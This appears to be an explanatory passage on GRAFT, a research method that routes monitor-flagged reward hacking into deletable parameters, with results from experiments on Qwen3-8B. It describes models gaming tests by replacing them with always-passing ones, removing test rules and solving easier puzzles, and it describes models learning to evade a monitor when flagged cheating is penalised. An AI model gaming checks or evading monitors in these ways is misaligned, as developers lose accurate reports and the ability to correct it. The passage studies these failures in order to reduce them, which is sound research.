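In October 2026, Anthropic's research blog described GRAFT, a related method that puts the shortcut into removable parameters instead of a removable prompt. Hu, Ward and colleagues designed it for monitors that miss some kinds of cheating (*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, 2026).

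In a simple example from the accompanying paper, a small model answers questions such as "What color is a banana?", and a flaw in the reward gives it extra credit for using words like "actually" and "indeed". The monitor catches "actually" but not "indeed". If the developer penalises whatever the monitor catches, the model learns to exploit the flaw by using "indeed" instead.

GRAFT changes which parameters the reward updates and leaves the reward itself unchanged. The developer adds two sets of parameters to the model. Ordinary attempts update both sets, while attempts flagged by a monitor update only one, which the developer deletes after training. Flagging an attempt doesn't reduce its reward, so the model gains no reward by evading the monitor.

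*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B with arithmetic puzzles. The model could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passed, by removing a rule from the test, or by solving an easier puzzle. The monitor detected only the replaced tests. With a penalty, the model stopped replacing tests but removed the rule in about 26% of attempts, so a developer who relied on the monitor would have seen no cheating. Inoculation reduced cheating but didn't end it. With GRAFT, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of attempts during training, but after the deletion it hardly cheated, and its solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

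In this case, the undetected kinds of cheating never became established, probably because the detected kind kept earning reward and the model had little to gain from another. That can't explain all the results, because in some of the smaller experiments the model used undetected shortcuts throughout training, and the deletion still reduced them. Ward and colleagues suggest that similar shortcuts rely on the same deleted parameters, but they call their evidence for this weak.

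The method often improved performance on the intended task less than a penalty did. If the model starts producing only shortcuts, it has no correct attempts left to learn from. Some useful skills may also end up in the deleted parameters. In two of six small test environments, performance fell almost to zero unless the researchers also trained the remaining parameters separately.

Ward and colleagues used only simple rules as monitors in their reinforcement learning experiments, and they chose the settings because penalties fail there. They did not test a language-model judge as the monitor. GRAFT also needs a monitor that detects at least some of the cheating. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* tested a version without labelled examples, which suppressed only about 63% of the hacking.

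For document graders, success would depend on how similar the detected and undetected failures are. A monitor that catches tables with repeated rows might also help remove the habit of filling rows with made-up values, since a model can use either to get the row count right without reading the input. The monitor seems less likely to help when a model changes "some" to "all" while revising a report, because the model can make that mistake while honestly trying to shorten a sentence.
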